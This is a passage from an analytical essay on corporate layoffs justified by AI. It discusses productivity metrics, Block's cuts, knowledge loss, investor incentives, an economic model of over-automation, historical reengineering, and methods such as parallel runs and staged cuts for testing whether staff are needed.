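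In their account, people divide their time between producing things and maintaining their ability to produce them. Suppose the six engineers at the invoicing company together spend one person's worth of time on component updates, recovery drills and similar work. If the manager moves that time to new features, feature work rises 20% in the first week, from five people's worth to six. The ability to produce declines slowly, so the effects appear months later and look like a separate problem. The manager concludes that the team had slack. Once failures start, fixing them leaves the team less time for prevention, so the next quarter is worse.

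A quiet period after a cut is much weaker evidence than it seems that the dropped work was useless. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a year is 10% if the work was useless and 30% if it was useful, and a manager starts out thinking both are equally likely. A year without an incident would happen 90% of the time if the work was useless and 70% of the time if it was useful, so it should lower her estimate that the work was useful only from 50% to 44%. Even five such years in a row would lower it only to 22%.

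Preventive work that succeeds can look the same as work that was never needed, because nothing breaks in either case. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on the day. Engineers took this as proof that the work had succeeded. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done far less and also had few serious failures. The engineers replied that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for everyone else. Both sides had a case, and the same doubt applies when an engineer says her work kept things from breaking. To find out whether a particular task is needed, a company has to stop doing it where failure would do little harm, such as on a test copy of the system.

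### Code, tickets and other targets

In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project asked engineers to report each week how many lines of code they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it about six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter. He entered minus 2,000 on the form, and after a few more weeks the managers stopped asking him to fill it in.

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down when governments used them to steer the economy. An indicator tracks something valuable because nobody has a reason to influence it. Once pay or job security depends on it, people find the easiest way to raise it. With closed tickets, for example, an engineer who answers the same complaint forty times closes forty tickets, while a colleague who removes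 the cause closes one. A company that uses ticket counts to decide whom to keep will keep the less useful engineer, even if nobody cheats.

AI makes these counts even less useful. Ten years ago, a large volume of code at least meant that somebody had worked hard. An agent can now produce it in minutes, so the count is a poor measure even of effort. Yet companies still use such counts to justify cuts. In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, cited a 40% productivity gain per engineer since September from using AI tools to get code and features into production. She also cited a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that. This is a better example because somebody needed the model, but it is a single, new project.

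Even a well-chosen measure of output would miss some losses. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a company whose staff learn by doing the work that AI now takes over. The company saves on wages in every version of the model, so its managers can't tell from the savings whether junior staff are still becoming senior ones. Without an apprenticeship scheme, and at the manager's own discount rate, the savings are more than ten times the measurable part of the loss. The paper concludes that she is making no mistake by her own accounts, because no account records the loss of skill. This result comes from a model and depends on how soon managers expect to move on. But better training for managers would not fix the problem it describes, which lies in what the company records.

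Companies still have good reason to measure work, because without numbers managers rely on impressions, which favour people who talk well in meetings. Impressions can also be wrong, and developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged even their own speed. A company can choose measures that are harder to inflate, such as whether customers use a feature or how long an outage lasts, and can avoid tying anyone's job to them.

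### Three weeks at Block

Executives mostly see AI in demonstrations or try it themselves on small tasks. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* that Block's leaders experimented with the latest AI tools over the holidays at the end of 2025 and came back convinced that the company had to change. They asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, satisfy its regulators and meet its growth commitments. They decided on a 40% cut, and went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks.

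A weekend project is the best case for AI. It starts from scratch, the person who asked for it also judges it, and nobody depends on it afterwards. People also remember and share the attempts that worked, which makes AI look even better. An agent that succeeds half the time has a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but in daily operation its failures matter too.

Ahuja describes a less hasty process. She told Estrada that the decision ended a two-year effort, that Block had used its own agent, goose, internally for about 18 months, and that leaders across the company had built the plans from the bottom up with no target percentage. Block's leaders were right to ask about keeping the service up and complying with regulators, since a count of code changes leaves out those duties. But three weeks was too short to test the answers. Dorsey said Block had kept some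 extra staff in case it made mistakes in its calculations, and that it had made some.

Some broader evidence suggests that managers' enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to its effect on productivity. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues analysed what managers said about AI in about 10,000 earnings calls. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) reports that the managers were consistently optimistic, but that their optimism had no significant relationship with their firms' productivity. Employees' feelings about AI, taken from Glassdoor reviews, did have a significant relationship with it. But managers use earnings calls to persuade investors, so their tone there may differ from what they believe. In an Atlanta Fed study that Ma cites, about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies.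 Employees of productive firms may also be happier about everything, including AI, which could explain the link between their feelings and productivity.

### Knowledge that leaves first

A company that dismisses some employees can't control whether the others stay. In May 2026 the software company Syndio eliminated several roles and redefined others, asking the employees in the redefined roles to take on more responsibility and a quota. Its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, assumed they would accept because the job market was weak. Within a few months, several of the people she had meant to keep resigned. Colacurcio (2026) writes in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* that people sometimes don't understand the value of employees' knowledge until it is gone. In August Syndio rehired a labour economist who had worked there for five years before it dismissed him in May.

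Resignations often follow a layoff. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found in 2008 that laying off just 1% of staff was associated with a rise of about 31% in a company's rate of voluntary departures. Part of that rise must come from people leaving companies that were already in trouble. The people who find new jobs most easily tend to go first, and in an engineering team these often include whoever understands the oldest and most important system. Handovers are harder still with dismissed engineers, because many companies cut off their access the same day to protect their systems. Ma's team also found that employees' comments on AI became sharply more negative after their employer announced AI layoffs, and people who expect to be next have little reason to write down what they know.

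It is less certain how much a company loses this way. In 2019 Guilherme Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular open-source projects. In 16% of them, all the main developers had left, and 41% of those projects survived because new people took over. So a program can survive the loss of its developers more often than Peter Naur would have predicted. Some of the others may have ended because nobody wanted the software any more. A company can also pay for a handover, which volunteers rarely provide.

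### Investors and rivals

Some cuts would happen even if managers knew exactly what their staff did. Block's shares rose almost 20% after it announced that it would dismiss nearly half its staff, and other chief executives noticed the rise. The layoffs can't account for all of it, because the same announcement included strong results and a higher forecast for 2026.

Most executives who cut staff to please investors would be disappointed. Ma and his colleagues looked at hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share price reaction to the AI layoffs was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or negligible. According to the Taiwanese site TechNews, CNBC found that shares fell at 56% of 23 large companies after AI-linked cuts, and that the average fall among those companies was about 25%. A fall of that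 size must have other causes as well. Still, executives who expect their shares to rise seem to be copying a minority of companies.

Companies may also cut staff before AI can do the work because investors reward promises. In January 2026 Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan published a survey of 1,006 executives in *Harvard Business Review*, in which 60% said their organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Large cuts in anticipation of AI were reported by 21%, about ten times the 2% who reported large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use. The 60% is hard to reconcile with the 14% of McKinsey's respondents who said that AI had reduced their headcount, unless many executives count unfilled vacancies or cuts they would have made anyway.

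Comparison with other firms adds to the pressure. Fortune (2025) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 41% of companies worldwide expected to shrink their workforces over five years because of AI, so a chief executive with no such plan can expect questions. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* quotes the finance chief of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, who told investors that "Nothing is off limits" while justifying 2,500 job cuts. It also repeats the story that IBM laid off 8,000 people in favour of AI agents. That layoff never took place, so a company that used it as a benchmark would be misled.

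Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that competition leads firms to automate too much even when every one of them foresees the result. Their reasoning is that workers are also customers. In their model, *N* identical firms sell the same product, and each can have AI do a task for *c* instead of paying a worker *w*, which saves *s* = *w* − *c*. A dismissed worker recovers a fraction *η* of her income elsewhere and used to spend a fraction *λ* of it on the industry's product. Each dismissal therefore costs the industry

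$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

in sales. The firm that dismisses her keeps the whole saving but bears only its own share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*. Each further task is also harder to hand to AI, and *k* measures how quickly that difficulty grows. The share of its work that each firm chooses to automate, and the share that would be best for all the firms together, are then

$$\alpha_{\text{each}} = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k} \qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

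Suppose a worker costs 100, AI costs 30, a dismissed worker replaces 30% of her income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's product. Replacing a worker with AI then saves 70 but loses the industry 35 in sales. With *k* set at 100, the firms do best as a group if each automates 35% of its work.

| Firms in the industry | Work each firm automates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% |
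| 5 | 63% |
| 20 | 68% |

A monopolist automates the right amount because it bears the whole loss in sales that its automation causes. With twenty rivals, each firm automates nearly twice as much as would be best for all of them. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm profits from automating more whatever the others do. In a version of the model where AI also produces more than a person, the excess automation grows, since each firm hopes to take customers from the others, though in the end none does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would eliminate the excess.

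The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that people spend half of their income on the product of the industry that dismissed them. An engineer who loses her job at the invoicing company has probably never bought invoicing software, so *ℓ* there is close to zero and the trap almost disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so modelling a single industry is a cautious choice. They also accept that the effect may be too small to detect if dismissed workers find new jobs quickly, and they describe a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. Their basic model assumes that AI does each task as well as the worker did, so it explains why firms that judge the work correctly might still cut too far, but not why Commonwealth Bank thought its call-centre staff were redundant.

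### What reengineering's advocates conceded

Companies went through something similar in the 1990s with business process reengineering, which meant redesigning work from scratch around computers instead of using them to speed up the old steps. Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor, launched the idea in *Harvard Business Review* in 1990, and his 1993 book with the consultant James Champy sold millions of copies.

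Hammer's favourite example was Ford's department for paying suppliers, which employed more than 500 people in North America. Ford had hoped to cut a fifth of those jobs with better computers. Then it found that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same work with five people. Much like the people Suchman had watched, Ford's clerks spent most of their time on cases where the order, the delivery note and the invoice disagreed. Ford put its orders in a shared database, had the receiving dock check each delivery against it, and paid for those that matched without an invoice. By Hammer's account, the department shrank by three quarters.

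Few projects went that well. Hammer and Champy themselves guessed that 50% to 70% of the companies that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Champy opened a second book in 1995 by admitting that reengineering was in trouble. The same year Davenport, who had helped start the movement and later co-wrote the 2026 survey, published an essay called "The Fad That Forgot People". He complained that companies had treated staff as interchangeable parts and that the word "reengineering" had become a cover for layoffs. In 1996 Hammer told the *Wall Street Journal* that, as an engineer, he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

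The comparison partly favours companies that are cutting staff today. Productivity in the United States grew faster from the mid-1990s, and economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that companies gained most from computers when they also reorganised their work. The idea may have been sound even though many of the projects were not. AI agents are also improving every few months, so a team that is too small in 2026 might be large enough in 2028. But Ford's success depended on studying the clerks' work closely enough to see why the papers disagreed, and on removing the cause before cutting jobs.

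### When staff are wrong about their own work

Ford's 500 clerks were busy and skilled, but most of them turned out to be unnecessary. If asked, they would have said the company could not manage without them, which was true under the old procedure.

People also unintentionally overrate their share of joint work. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples how much of each household job each spouse did. In most couples the two answers added up to more than 100%, probably because people remember their own efforts better than their spouse's. An engineer whose job is at stake also has a motive to describe their work generously, and can do so by claiming hidden work, which is hard to check.

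Organisations also accumulate unneeded work. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson noted in 1955 that between 1914 and 1928 the British navy lost two thirds of its large warships while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%, though he was writing satire, and ships had become more complicated. Many large job cuts since then have had nothing to do with a misjudgement about AI. Fortune (2026) attributes cuts of 14,000 jobs at Amazon and 1,700 at ASML, which makes chip-making machines, to healthy, growing companies trimming corporate bloat. Dorsey admits that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because it ran separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but says it corrected this in 2024.

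Twitter's layoffs suggest that companies don't always underestimate their engineers. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within about six months had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500, before AI agents could do any of the work. Many former engineers predicted that the site would fail within days or weeks. It had several outages and at times didn't work properly for some users, but it survived. Twitter also lost about half of its advertising revenue, by Musk's own figure, after cutting many of the people who removed abusive posts. Much of that loss came from advertisers' distrust of Musk, so it is hard to tell how much came from the cuts to moderation. The engineers seem to have overestimated how soon the site would break, and Musk seems to have underestimated how much some of the other staff did for advertisers.

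### Finding out before the cut

The cheapest way for a company to check what its staff do is to record their work for some weeks. *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done* describes a Dutch team's similar attempt on a hospital ward. The team used Hollnagel's method of mapping each activity and what it depends on to compare the official procedure for restraining patients with what staff did. They reported that the mapping was very effective at exposing the differences, but they studied only one ward, were judging their own work, and weren't deciding whom to dismiss.

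An engineer's log would cover the questions they answer, the alerts they dismiss and the changes they talk a customer out of, as well as their tickets. The log alone won't be enough. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a publication on hospital safety, cites a review which found that different detection methods mostly find different problems, and it recommends combining them. A company could compare the log with chat records, on-call alerts and a few days spent sitting next to people. The comparison would also protect against inflated entries, which staff will write if they are told the log will decide who loses their job.

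A six-week log includes nearly everything that happens weekly or monthly. But it has less than an even chance of including a quarterly task, and only about one chance in nine of including a yearly one, such as the April export for one accountant. The company has to look for these less frequent tasks separately, in last year's calendar and in the list of passwords and certificates that will expire.

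Planned absence tests whether anyone else can do an employee's work. US banking regulators advise banks to make staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks of leave, because fraud tends to come to light when the person hiding it is away. Absence exposes missing knowledge in the same way. Since 2006, Google has run yearly exercises in which staff act as if a disaster had cut off part of the company, such as its California headquarters. Kripa Krishnan, who ran them, wrote in 2012 about a drill in which a data centre needed diesel for its generators and nobody knew how to get an emergency purchase approved. An engineer's two-week holiday costs the company nothing extra, and a list of everything that went wrong while she was away is a better guide to what she does than her job description.

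To learn whether AI can take over a task, a company can do a parallel run, in which the agent and the staff both do the work and the company compares the results but uses only the staff's. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks come close to this. A parallel run would also have warned Commonwealth Bank, which could have checked whether calls to its staff really fell before it declared 45 jobs redundant.

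A parallel run gives stronger evidence about work that comes up often. If an agent gets through *n* cases without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean cases. A team that releases 80 changes a month can collect those in under four months, but at four incidents a month, 300 incidents would take more than six years, and the company would have replaced the agent several times by then. Teams can rehearse failures to get more cases, but only failures that somebody has thought of. A parallel run also means paying for both systems, so companies that want quick savings skip it.

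Finally, a company can cut jobs in stages and keep the cuts reversible. Meta had planned two waves, so it could cancel the second when the agents performed worse than expected. Commonwealth Bank could undo its cut within weeks largely because the 45 people had not yet taken other jobs. Block considered a series of smaller cuts but rejected it, partly to protect morale, since each round would leave everyone waiting for the next. Ma's finding about fear and the resignations at Syndio suggest that this is a serious objection. One answer is to move people to other work in the company instead of dismissing them, and to announce in advance the conditions under which they would return to their old jobs.

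Whether the delay is worth its cost depends on the job. Suppose the invoicing company wants to dispense with two engineers who cost $150,000 a year each, but keeps them on other work for six months, at a cost of at most $150,000. Suppose there is a one in three chance that it needs them after all and, if it does, a two in three chance that it finds out within six months. Waiting is then worthwhile if losing them by mistake would cost more than about $675,000, or less if you count the useful work they do in the meantime. Losing two people who restyle the website wouldn't cost that much, but losing the only two who understand how the program corrects an invoice already sent to the tax office easily could.
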